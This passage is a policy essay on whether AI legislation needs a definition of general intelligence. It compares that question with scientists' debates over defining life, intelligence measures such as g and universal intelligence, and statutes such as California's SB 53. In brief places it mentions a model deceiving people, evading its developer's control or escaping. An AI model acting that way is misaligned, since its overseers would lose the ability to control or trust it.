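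He supports this with the history of virus research. By the end of the eighteenth century, the English doctor Edward Jenner had shown that inoculating people with cowpox, a mild disease, protected them against smallpox. Nobody yet had a germ theory of disease, but Jenner could do without one because he could see whether the people he inoculated fell ill.

A century later bacteriologists had the germ theory, together with a set of rules, known as Koch's postulates after the German doctor Robert Koch, for proving that a microbe causes a disease. One rule required researchers to isolate the microbe and grow it in a pure culture. This works for many bacteria but not for viruses, which multiply only inside the cells of a host. Scientists did not have a comprehensive theory of viral infection until the early twentieth century. Schoenmakers thinks this was probably partly because they had come to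 picture every germ as a self-sufficient cell.

The definition can only have been part of the reason. A virus may measure about 30 nanometres, far too small for an ordinary light microscope, while bacteria are at least thirty times as long. Researchers would have struggled to find viruses under any definition. Some also knew of diseases that did not fit the postulates and suggested that invisible microbes caused them. Schoenmakers presents the episode as a missed chance to prevent disease, not as an overlooked hazard. Still, it shows how a good test for one kind of case can become a requirement for all cases. The same could happen to a test that legislators write with today's AI systems in mind.

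Research teams can each choose a definition, but a statute cannot leave the choice to its readers, because a company needs to know whether the law applies to it. A statute can contain several triggers, however, as the Sanders-Casar bill does. If meeting any one of them is enough, the law will miss fewer dangerous systems, which is the protection Schoenmakers has in mind, but it will also cover more harmless ones. Requiring a system to meet all of them has the opposite effect.

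### What 68 experts wrote

Experts define life in many different ways. *What Lives?* (Bender, Kofman and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers in biology, physics, computer science and other fields to define life in no more than three sentences, and analysed 68 answers. The physicist Chris Adami wrote that "Life is information that can replicate itself", while the biologist Denis Noble called life "self-creating agency". Others declined to give a definition.

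The researchers then had three language models each score every pair of definitions from −1 (opposed frameworks) to 1 (closely matching frameworks). They averaged the scores and used an algorithm that starts with each definition in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. They stopped when another merger would have joined clearly different ideas, which left eight groups.

Two groups contained 45 of the 68 definitions of life. The 24 definitions in one group describe life as a system that maintains itself, pursues goals and processes information. The 21 in the other describe it as a process that organises itself by using up energy. The smallest groups had two definitions each. Bender and colleagues see an emerging consensus in the two large groups.

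The evidence for a consensus is weak. The three models, working separately, sorted the definitions into between seven and eleven groups, and all three agreed on whether two definitions belonged together for only 53.7 per cent of the pairs. When the researchers sorted the answers by hand, the most common theme, which included self-organisation, appeared in 29 per cent of them. The researchers also chose the respondents, of whom forty-one worked in the United States and two were co-authors of the study. They do not claim that the study represents any field.

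The disagreement is much better established. Some of the respondents argued with each other by email, and Kofman, Adami and colleagues (2026) published the exchange as *Defining Life: A Conversation*. They report that experts still disagree even about whether a definition is possible or useful. This is consistent with Machery's expectation that different disciplines would define life differently, and also with the pragmatists' view that the disagreement does no harm.

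More than half of the 68 definitions treated life as a matter of degree. The biologist Daniel McShea, one of the respondents, expects life to turn out to have many dimensions, as happiness does. He guesses that earthworms are probably very alive, viruses much less so, hurricanes a little and rocks negligibly. To measure life this way, someone would have to decide which dimensions count and how much to weight each, which would require something close to a theory.

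### Grading the evidence instead

Astrobiologists have found grading evidence for life easier than grading life itself. Brack (2025), in *Reflections on Keywords*, accepts that mission planners have to specify what to look for, but sees little help in the more than a hundred definitions of life, which often conflict. He suggests describing life by a list of capabilities instead.

NASA scientists published a list of this kind in 2018, the Ladder of Life Detection. It has 15 features of life as we know it, including complex organic molecules and amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, according to NASA's *Climbing the Ladder to Life Detection*. The scientists sorted the features roughly by how likely each is to indicate life, and described how a robotic mission could measure them. No single feature is meant to settle whether life is present. Mary Voytek, a senior NASA scientist, warns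 that "Many of the molecules that are used by life can be formed without life."

Marc Neveu, the lead author of the Ladder paper, later worked with James Green of NASA and others on how to grade the strength of a whole case. *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth* (Green, Hoehler and colleagues, 2021) proposed the seven-level Confidence of Life Detection scale. At level 1, scientists have found a possible sign of life, such as a structure or gas that organisms can produce. At level 2 they have ruled out contamination, at level 3 they have shown that a biological explanation fits the environment, and at level 4 they have ruled out non-biological sources. To reach levels 5 and 6, they need independent lines of evidence and must rule out the rival explanations that other scientists propose in response. Level 7 requires a follow-up investigation, perhaps with its own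 space mission.

Green and colleagues apply the scale to the Martian meteorite whose magnetite crystals some researchers interpreted in 1996 as signs of ancient microbes. The public heard first that there had been life on Mars and then that there had not. On the scale, the finding could count as level 3, because its discoverers had found features that organisms can produce, shown that these came from Mars, and argued that Mars was probably habitable when they formed. They had not ruled out non-biological causes. Green and colleagues expect some findings to drop down the scale as other scientists examine them, and do not regard this as failure. They estimate that NASA's Perseverance rover could reach level 3 by itself, and that scientists could reach level 6 or higher by studying its samples on Earth.

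Definitions still matter when scientists use the scale. Green and colleagues ask scientists to say, when they report a finding, whether their interpretation depends on a particular definition of life. Scientists also have to judge when they have ruled out every non-biological source, which Green and colleagues concede may be very hard for distant planets. People who disagree about whether oxidants in Martian soil explain the Viking results would also disagree about whether those results reach level 4. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found scales like this useful but thought it would be hard to get all scientists to adopt the same one.

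Green and colleagues also separate stringent measurements from inclusive ones. A stringent measurement produces few false positives but may miss life that is there, and an inclusive one does the reverse. They do not rank one above the other, since the better choice depends on the target and on what scientists already know. Legislators face the same choice between under-inclusion and over-inclusion, but officials have to decide whether a company must comply now, whereas scientists can publish a level 3 finding and wait for more evidence. A graded scale would help officials only if the law attached duties to its levels, for example reporting at a low level and a ban at a high one.

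Some scientists think that efforts to find life on other planets rest on a mistake. H. B. Smith and C. Mathis argued in *The futility of exoplanet biosignatures* (2022) that without a definition of life, or at least well-defined hypotheses about living planets, missions to look for life test nothing definite. Apai, Barnes and colleagues, in *A Terminology and Quantitative Framework for Assessing the Habitability* (2025), report Smith and Mathis's conclusion that such missions are searches in the dark whose cost nobody can justify. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues, in *Searching for Life, Mindful of Lyfe's Possibilities* (2022), make the milder point that every attempt to detect life relies on scientists' existing assumptions about what life is.

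Apai and colleagues accept that without a universal definition of life there can be no universal definition of a habitable place, so they ask whether a particular metabolism could work in a particular place. One model gives the probable conditions in a place, such as the rock below the surface of Mars, and another gives the probability that the metabolism could work in those conditions. Together they give the probability that organisms with that metabolism could live there, which new measurements can raise or lower. So scientists can test a definite claim without defining life, as long as they specify the kind of life they mean. Ruling out every metabolism they have modelled would still not show that Mars is lifeless.

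## The case for leaving general intelligence out of the law

A landlord who turns away tenants because of their race breaks the law whether she relied on a chatbot, a spreadsheet or her own judgement, and nobody has to decide how intelligent the chatbot is. On this view, legislators who want to prevent particular harms or supervise particular companies can specify those harms or companies in the statute, without a theory or even a working definition of general intelligence.

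Nicholas Garcia makes this argument about AI in general in the closing essay of the handbook by Adams and colleagues, which he helped edit. AI makes some risks larger, more visible or harder to trace, he writes, but "rarely invents those risks from whole cloth". Discrimination, unsafe products, deception and invasions of privacy are older than AI. He wants drafters to ask whether their bill's aims depend on covering AI as such. If they don't, a definition of AI only gives the law one more way to go out of date.

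Garcia also points to drafters' repeated failure to define AI in a way that companies cannot easily evade and that leaves out ordinary software. He concludes that AI is a changing cluster of techniques and business practices, partly shaped by marketing, and not a stable category. Since companion terms such as "consequential decision" already determine who must comply with many statutes, he suggests that they may sometimes be enough without a definition of AI. His argument is stronger for general intelligence, which has no agreed examples, unlike AI. But the difficulty of defining a term is weak evidence that a law can do without it. Courts have argued for generations about what counts as "reasonable" care, and negligence law could not function without the idea.

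His historical examples concern laws that drafters modelled on the technology of their day. Early US telecommunications law assumed voice calls, each of which held a circuit open between two telephones. Regulators struggled to classify data networks, which break messages into packets that share the same lines. Early internet copyright law assumed that central companies could monitor their services and take down infringing material when notified. That suited large platforms but not peer-to-peer networks, whose users swap files directly. The law favoured platforms because they were easier to see and hold responsible, not because legislators had decided they were better.

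### Rules about conduct and harm

The simplest way to leave AI out is to forbid an act or a harm, whatever tool someone used. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that the law already forbids many likely misuses of AI, such as identity theft or sharing sexual images of children. The common law also requires people, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to injure others. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have written that duty into statute for developers of the largest models and let the attorney general seek damages for mass casualties or losses above $500 million.

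Judges have long experience with words like "theft" and "injury" but not with "general intelligence", and a case about harm gives them a victim and a loss to examine. Rules about harm also continue to apply when technology changes, because fraud committed with better software is still fraud.

### Rules about decisions

The sponsors of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill on automated decisions, have revised it twice. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) defines an "automated decision system" as any system, software or process that uses computation and whose result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". This definition includes spreadsheets. B Cavello, who wrote about the 2022 version in the handbook, defends their inclusion, arguing that spreadsheets matter a great deal when people use them to make important decisions.

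The bill instead applies to "critical decisions", which significantly affect someone's access to, or the cost of, such things as education, work, health care, housing, loans or legal services. A business that uses software for these decisions is covered if it has average annual receipts above $50 million, is worth more than $250 million, or uses identifying information about more than a million consumers for such systems. The limits are lower for suppliers. Covered businesses would have to assess the effects of their systems before and after putting them to use.

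Colorado has enacted a law of this type. Its 2024 AI Act used a definition of AI derived from the OECD's. In May 2026 the state replaced that act with one whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Employers, lenders, insurers and others must tell people when software will materially influence a consequential decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role, and the person can ask for a human to review the outcome.

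The National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) notes that the new statute never uses the term "artificial intelligence". Its exemptions still refer to the technology, however. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* exempts calculators by name, but it exempts spreadsheets only if a person has to analyse them and they involve no machine learning, foundation models or large language models. The act defines none of those three terms. The change also doesn't show that the old definition had failed, because the National Law Review attributes the narrower law partly to a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against the old act's rules on discrimination.

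Drafters who drop "AI" also have to define "decision". Adams and colleagues point out that the 2022 bill left the word undefined, so a lawyer could argue that a decision is a psychological process and that software never makes one. Companies could have avoided the 2019 version's requirements by describing their processes as less automated than they were. Other drafters have covered too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine a Texas bill, under serious consideration until March 2025, that covered small choices leading up to a larger one. A business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

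Their main objection is that some dangers arise before anyone uses a system. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users probably can't detect this and may be the ones it deceives, so it makes little sense to put the duty on them. Legislators would also have to predict the important uses of systems that people can apply to almost anything. Rules about decisions therefore work well for loans and job applications but poorly for the dangers that led Sanders and Casar to write about superintelligence.

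### Rules about companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build the most powerful systems. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare two ways of regulating risky products. US drug regulation applies to individual drugs, because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Financial regulation often applies to institutions, because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. They think AI developers are more like banks. A widely used system faces new attacks all the time, and some dangers don't come from a model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or a foreign government that steals a secret algorithm.

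Rules about companies also avoid some disputes over definitions. Developers constantly adjust and combine their models, so if a law requires a safety report for every new model, somebody has to decide when an altered model counts as new. A law that covers the company can avoid that question by requiring a report every few months on whatever the company is building.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that the lack of a theory is a reason to leave abilities out of the law's trigger. They say one of the main purposes of regulating AI now is to learn how to measure dangerous abilities and which ones should cause alarm, since researchers disagree about both. A law that applied only to systems with dangerous abilities would require answers before officials could start collecting the evidence, and it would give companies a reason not to look for such abilities. This argument holds even if a good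 theory of general intelligence is on its way, since companies' reports could help researchers develop one.

Their own sample clause still relies on the idea of general intelligence, however, because it defines the relevant research partly by its aim of producing models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". They offer the wording only as an illustration, and it would cause less trouble in this clause than in a ban. Few companies spend a billion dollars a year on anything similar, so the phrase is needed mainly to distinguish an AI laboratory from, say, a carmaker developing self-driving software. Officials could also judge a company's aim from its plans and budgets without testing any system.

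Lawfare reports that the executive branch is actively considering a related proposal, an industry body for AI whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Its founders would still need to decide which developers count as frontier developers.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, combines a test of company size with a definition of harm. Its heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a developer cannot get below the limit by splitting itself up. The company must also have trained, or started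 to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, so a bank that only uses chatbots does not qualify, however high its revenue.

The act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. It must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

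- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The act does not cover risks from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, risks from lawful activity by the federal government, or harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage, according to the copy of the act in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

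An official can apply nearly all of this by finding out how many people were hurt, what the model did and who had control of it, without asking whether the model is intelligent. The murder clause is harder to apply because murder depends on the killer's state of mind, so a court would have to imagine a human who did what the model did and decide what that person was thinking. Gerke and Feldman objected that nobody could prove that a machine thinks, and the clause avoids that problem only by putting a hypothetical person in the machine's place. The single-incident limit could also exclude a model that carried out thousands of small thefts but never caused a billion-dollar loss in one event.

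Revenue and computation determine which companies have the heavier duties, and the definition of catastrophic risk determines what those companies must plan for. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

The act still refers to generality, since a frontier model must be a "foundation model", defined in part as one "designed for generality of output". The act gives no measure of generality, but companies will seldom need one because the computation requirement usually determines whether a model is covered.

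### Harms that no court can undo

Damages and prison sentences come after someone has been hurt, though the threat of them may deter people. Money can partly compensate the victims of a car crash, but no court could reverse the release of an engineered pathogen or recover control of a system that had escaped its developer, and a company cannot pay out more than it has.

Defenders can answer that laws often act on risk before any harm occurs. Drink-driving is a crime even if the driver gets home safely. Neither SB 53 nor the Algorithmic Accountability Act needs a definition of general intelligence to act early. SB 53 requires companies to plan for catastrophic risks in advance, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act would require an assessment before a company puts a system to use.

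Planning is a weak safeguard if the company decides how much risk to accept. Under SB 53, each large developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the penalty is small compared with the billion-dollar losses the act describes. Miranda Bogen, writing about SB 53 in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, warns that companies may produce the required documents without changing what they do. A law that regulates companies could be much stricter. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the possibility of licences and constant inspections, as at nuclear power plants, without endorsing it.

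However, an inspector who can stop a project needs grounds for doing so. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal AI law, reports that the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". This lets officials stop a danger that nobody has defined, but developers cannot know in advance what the government will block, and a court would find it hard to tell whether officials had treated two companies alike.

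### A small firm with a strong model

California's legislators acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. Developers below the revenue limit already have some duties if their models pass the limit on computation, such as publishing basic information about each model and reporting serious safety incidents. Developers below both limits have no such duties under the act.

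The choice of financial measure also affects which companies a law covers. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no customers would escape SB 53's heavier duties, which depend on revenue, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's test of research spending would cover it. Research spending is a better guide than revenue to whether a company is working on the most advanced systems, though revenue better shows whether it can afford the paperwork.

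Neither measure helps if money stops being a good guide to ability. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could concentrate on big companies because the most capable models came from enormous initial training runs, which required resources governments could track. He saw growing evidence that this approach to building models was ending, with serious consequences for rules that depend on it. Similarly, in Garcia's copyright example, the takedown rules imposed duties on a kind of company and worked badly once people could share files without one.

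Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that companies change more slowly than models do, so legislators would need to update a test of company size less often. They also expect the most advanced developers to keep producing risks that appear nowhere else, which would justify special rules for those developers even after dangerous abilities had spread. On the risks from everyone else, they admit that "we do not have any very good answer". Strict controls on who may possess or use a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation, so they would rather see heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. This combination is reasonable if dangerous abilities appear at large companies first, because those companies' reports would give everyone else some warning. There would be no such warning if a small firm found a much better algorithm.

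### Bans on building a kind of system

Weitzel claims that legislators cannot write rules for a technology they cannot define. Colorado's act is a counterexample, at least for software that helps make decisions about people. His claim is much more convincing for a ban such as the one Sanders and Casar propose on superintelligence, because a developer has to know before starting work which systems it may not build, and it cannot learn that from a rule about harm or a list of companies.

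Defenders could turn the ban into a licensing scheme, under which certain companies need permission to train a new system. Unless officials refused every application, they would have to say what makes a system too dangerous. Defenders could instead ban systems that can do specific things, such as evade human control. That avoids the word "intelligence", but somebody still has to define the ability and test for it before the system uses it. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow that a trigger based on clearly dangerous abilities might be reasonable, but they urge caution while the evidence for such abilities is so uncertain.

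Something can be hard to define and still be too dangerous to build. The difficulty of defining superintelligence therefore does not establish that legislators should never ban a kind of AI system, though some defenders may conclude that it does. Garcia does not make that argument. He writes that definitions are unavoidable in many contexts, and by his own test a ban on superintelligence is one of them, because the ban's purpose depends on what kind of system a company is building.

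## Whether general intelligence resembles life in the ways that matter

Some computer scientists have long seen that researchers agree on neither what life is nor what intelligence is. In his short history of AI, *2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007), Jürgen Schmidhuber argues that cars are alive under most definitions offered by researchers on artificial life, since cars multiply and evolve. Cars need mines, factories and human workers to do so, but an animal also needs a womb and trillions of bacteria. He asks how anyone can hope to define intelligence if people cannot agree about life. He answers that mathematicians can already define intelligence by describing the best possible problem solver.

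Cleland and Chyba's case for waiting to define life has three premises: life is a natural kind, biologists have no theory of it, and a definition is supposed to say what life is. Anyone who wants legislators to wait for a theory of general intelligence before defining it needs all three to hold for intelligence too. They also need to assume that legislators lose little by waiting, a premise that matters less in philosophy.

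### Is general intelligence a natural kind?

*Is metaphor a natural kind?* contrasts gold with things that weigh more than 50 kilograms. Once a chemist knows that a lump of metal is gold, she can predict much about it, such as how it will react with acid. Knowing that something weighs more than 50 kilograms tells her almost nothing else, because a piano and a pig have nothing in common that explains their weight. If general intelligence is like gold, then knowing that a system has it should let us predict much about the system that we have not tested.

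Some philosophers accept a looser sort of natural kind, which Richard Boyd called a homeostatic property cluster. Its members share many properties because some process tends to keep them together, though no single property is essential. *What's my age again?* gives the example of the species that includes wolves and dogs. Its members tend to have long snouts and tails because of their ancestry and development, but bulldogs have short snouts and some corgis have no tail. General intelligence could be such a cluster even if no single ability is essential to it.

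The best evidence that general intelligence is a natural kind is the g-factor, or g, which Charles Spearman proposed in 1904. Psychologists calculate g as the single score that accounts for the most variation across a set of mental tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that it typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of that variation. Separately designed sets of tests give almost the same g, and g predicts people's education, health and performance at work, which the tests do not measure.

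Psychologists disagree about why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. One explanation is that a single capacity, such as mental speed, contributes to every task. Godfrey Thomson proposed instead, in 1916, that each test draws on many small processes and that any two tests share some of them. Others think that abilities help each other grow during childhood. In the last two accounts, g, the general factor in test scores, is a useful summary, like an economic index, but causes nothing. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that a century of research has produced no consensus on the origin of g, although each explanation may be partly right.

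In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People's scores in sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and basketball would rise and fall together, so a statistician could extract a "physical g" from them. But even a very fit person could not do every physical task, such as surviving unprotected on Venus or at the bottom of the sea. Chollet thinks human intelligence is likewise broad by the standards of what it evolved for, but covers a small fraction of all conceivable tasks. For example, people are almost perfect at finding the shortest route between a few towns, but very bad at finding the longest.

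AI systems show a similar pattern in their scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models' results on ten widely used tests and found that one factor explained 75 per cent of the variation. Krakauer found 90 per cent in a smaller set of 19 models and five tests. Much of this may only reflect newer models being better at everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the share fell to 77 per cent, which is still higher than in people. But language models also have similar designs and learn from much the same text, so the factor may come from how companies build them and not from the nature of intelligence.

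Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four tests, this factor explained 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when companies began selling models that reason at length before answering. This is weak evidence, since the later group contained only four models. When he added models one at a time in order of release, the share on those tests never fell below 90 per cent.

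Several writers deny that general intelligence is a natural kind. Serpico (2018), in *What kind of kind is intelligence?*, concludes that general intelligence does not mark a real division in psychology and that there is no need to treat intelligence as any sort of kind. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik says, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) treats general intelligence as an evaluation of how a system behaves in context, not a property inside it. If that is right, "generally intelligent" is an evaluative description, like "good driver", rather than the name of a natural kind, like "gold".

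*Cognitive Capacities as Functional Natural Kinds*, however, argues that mental capacities can be natural kinds even if different mechanisms produce them, as when a damaged brain develops another way of doing the same thing. A person and a machine could then share a capacity even if their internal mechanisms had nothing in common. The paper adds that only evidence, not reflection on the concept, can establish whether a particular capacity is a natural kind. Present evidence suggests that general intelligence in people is at least a loose cluster of abilities, but it is much less clear whether the same abilities cluster in machines.

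The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom 4gravitons quotes in *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), draws a harsher comparison between general intelligence and phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Chemists eventually developed a theory of burning that did not include phlogiston. If Vallor is right, legislators who wait for a theory of general intelligence may get a theory of minds that does not contain the term, and still have no definition of it.

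### The nearest things to a theory

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) says that there are many definitions of general intelligence but "no plausible theory of it". That needs some qualification, because mathematicians do have a theory of an ideally intelligent agent. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had collected the seventy-one definitions, based a measure on it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They begin with an informal definition, that intelligence is the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

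Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, which may be a person, a program or anything else that chooses actions in response to what has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a market, that reacts to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

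The term 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight, and each extra bit of description halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit description about one millionth. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence.

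Under the formula, excelling at one task does not make a machine generally intelligent. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, earns a high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complicated, and Deep Blue fails almost everywhere else. A crude program that records which actions have earned rewards and mostly repeats them would score higher because it does slightly better than chance in a great many environments.

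However, nobody can calculate the score. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. A person who has a 500-bit program must rule out all the shorter ones, and the obvious way is to run them and see what they produce. Some will never stop, and no general method can identify which. Any program that describes the environment therefore sets an upper limit on K, but in general nobody can be certain that it is the shortest. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, so a real test could only sample them. Legg and Hutter accept this and say they are offering a definition, not a test.

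They also thought the choice of programming language, or more exactly reference machine, for measuring a program's length mattered little. A short translator can convert programs for one machine into programs for another, so the choice changes K by a limited number of bits. But each bit halves or doubles a weight, so 20 bits can change it a millionfold. Leike and Hutter (2015), correcting Hutter's earlier work, proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the score depends so heavily on this choice that it is "entirely subjective". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects using Occam's razor here altogether.

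Another problem for legislators is that nobody knows how people would score on the measure. Legg and Hutter say that a human should do well in very simple environments, but that it is hard to know about complex ones, since much of the brain specialises in handling information from the human senses. They even speculate that some learning programs might not be far behind people. A statute that used universal intelligence to define "human-level" AI would therefore lack both the machine's score and the human score to compare it with.

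Chollet rejects the idea of a universal scale. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, within a chosen range of tasks. Leaving out some weights and averages, his measure for each task is

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows about the task at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test situations differ from those that the simplest solution to the practice examples could handle. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, but one needs ten games of practice and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent.

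This definition explains why a high score on a familiar test can mislead. A developer can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data, but the system may still fail when the task changes. The definition also explains why a child who learns quickly seems bright, however much the child has yet to learn. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is everything people mean by the word.

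Chollet's definition has a serious fault as a way to classify machines for a law. A system that can already do a task before any practice scores poorly on that task, because it has learned nothing. Suppose a company trains a model on a vast amount of chemistry, and it can then tell anyone how to make a nerve agent. The model may have learned inefficiently, but the danger comes from what it can do. Chollet's formula also uses the same kind of shortest program as Legg and Hutter's, so people could only approximate it. Someone also has to decide which tasks count and how much each is worth, and Chollet calls the value of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective".

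Chollet proposed a practical test made of abstract puzzles that people find easy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that this family of tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. That might not trouble Chollet much, since he says that his definition is not the "one true" definition and is meant to guide research. A law that adopted it would be using it for a purpose he did not have in mind.

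The general factor in test scores, g, also gives an official little help in judging a single machine. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that g describes a population and does not measure how general any one agent is. The factor is derived from correlations between test scores, which depend on how scores vary from one test-taker to another. If every person's score on every test doubled, the correlations and g's share of the variation would stay the same, although everyone would be far more able. An individual's g score is a place in a ranking, and a machine's place would depend on which other machines were in the sample.

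None of this work lets an official classify an unfamiliar AI system the way a chemist can classify an unfamiliar liquid. There is therefore no theory of general intelligence in the sense that matters to a legislator, even though the theory of ideal agents is in some ways more exact than anything biologists have for life.

### A line that claims only to be a line

The remaining premise, that a definition is supposed to state what a thing is, fits science better than law. In many countries a person legally becomes an adult at eighteen, though nobody thinks their mind suddenly changes that day. Legislators needed an age at which people could vote and sign contracts, and a birth certificate makes age easy to check. They could have chosen seventeen or twenty-one. Because the age is a stipulation, a discovery about the brain might persuade legislators to change it but could not prove it false.

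The age of majority is only partly arbitrary. *What's my age again?* suggests that age categories correspond to clusters of biological, psychological and social characteristics. Most thirty-year-olds are more mature than most ten-year-olds, and a legal age of forty or of six would be absurd. Legislators therefore need to know roughly when people mature, but they do not need a theory of maturity to set the exact age. They could regulate AI the same way if they had a rough idea of which systems were dangerous and a criterion as easy to check as a date of birth.

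A law loses this protection when it claims that its line marks something real. If a ban applied to systems that "possess general intelligence" without defining the term, a company could call Gopnik to testify that no such systems exist. The prosecutor could call four researchers at the University of California San Diego, who argued in *Nature* in 2026 that such systems already exist. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they consider this conclusion "straightforward". The court would have to settle a dispute among scientists and philosophers before it could decide whether the company had broken the law. The law would also be harder to amend, since moving a line that supposedly marks a fact amounts to admitting a mistake.

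In *Philosophy and problems of the definition of Extraterrestrial Life*, the astronomer Jean Schneider (2011) attributes some of this confusion to the use of everyday words, which bring their old associations into any definition, unlike newly coined terms such as "pulsar". A statute could define "covered model" without misleading anyone, but defining "superintelligence" would encourage readers to assume that every system outside the definition was less clever than a human.

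In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, for example, a committee on terminology decided in 2018 that "intelligence" would mean the capacity to build technology that astronomers can detect from a distance. This is a sensible definition for people with radio telescopes, but it excludes everyone who lived before humans began sending out powerful radio signals about a century ago. That is harmless as a stipulation, but DeMarines (2026), in *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence*, thinks the definition has led astrobiologists to neglect the billions of years between the first cells and the first radio transmitters, including the evolution of language and toolmaking.

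DeMarines's evidence that astrobiology neglects intelligence is the programme of the 2026 Astrobiology Science Conference, the largest in the field. It had 23 sessions on signs of life, one on signs of technology, and none on intelligence. Researchers submitted only one abstract on intelligence. These figures are stronger evidence of the neglect than of its cause. Psychologists and animal researchers present their work on intelligence elsewhere, and astrobiologists may have more to say about gases they can hope to detect. DeMarines is also proposing a new field to fill the gap. Still, her complaint describes a real risk for AI law, that officials will stop looking at whatever the definition leaves out.

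A purely conventional line also has a drawback. If Congress defined AGI as any system that passed certain tests, an official would learn little from the label beyond the test results, and the label would justify only the duties that made sense given those results.

### Where the comparison holds

Biologists know only one example of life, and the idea of general intelligence comes mainly from one example, the human mind. Chollet observes that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, so they could not reveal an ability that humans lack. Animal research widens the evidence somewhat. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* reports that a single factor accounts for 38 to 43 per cent of the variation in how mice perform on a set of learning tasks, and that most bird species tested show something similar. But mice, birds and people share a common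 ancestor, just as all known organisms do.

Biologists have only one example of life to study, and AI systems don't provide an independent second example of intelligence, because language models learn from what people have written. Biologists would learn little about what all life must have in common from a Martian microbe that had travelled from Earth inside a meteorite, and it is unclear how far language models have the same limitation. But language models are much easier to experiment on than Martian microbes, because researchers can build thousands of them, change one thing at a time and see what happens. Cleland and Chyba expected a theory of life to come partly from making lifelike systems in the laboratory, so a theory of intelligence could arrive sooner than a theory of life.

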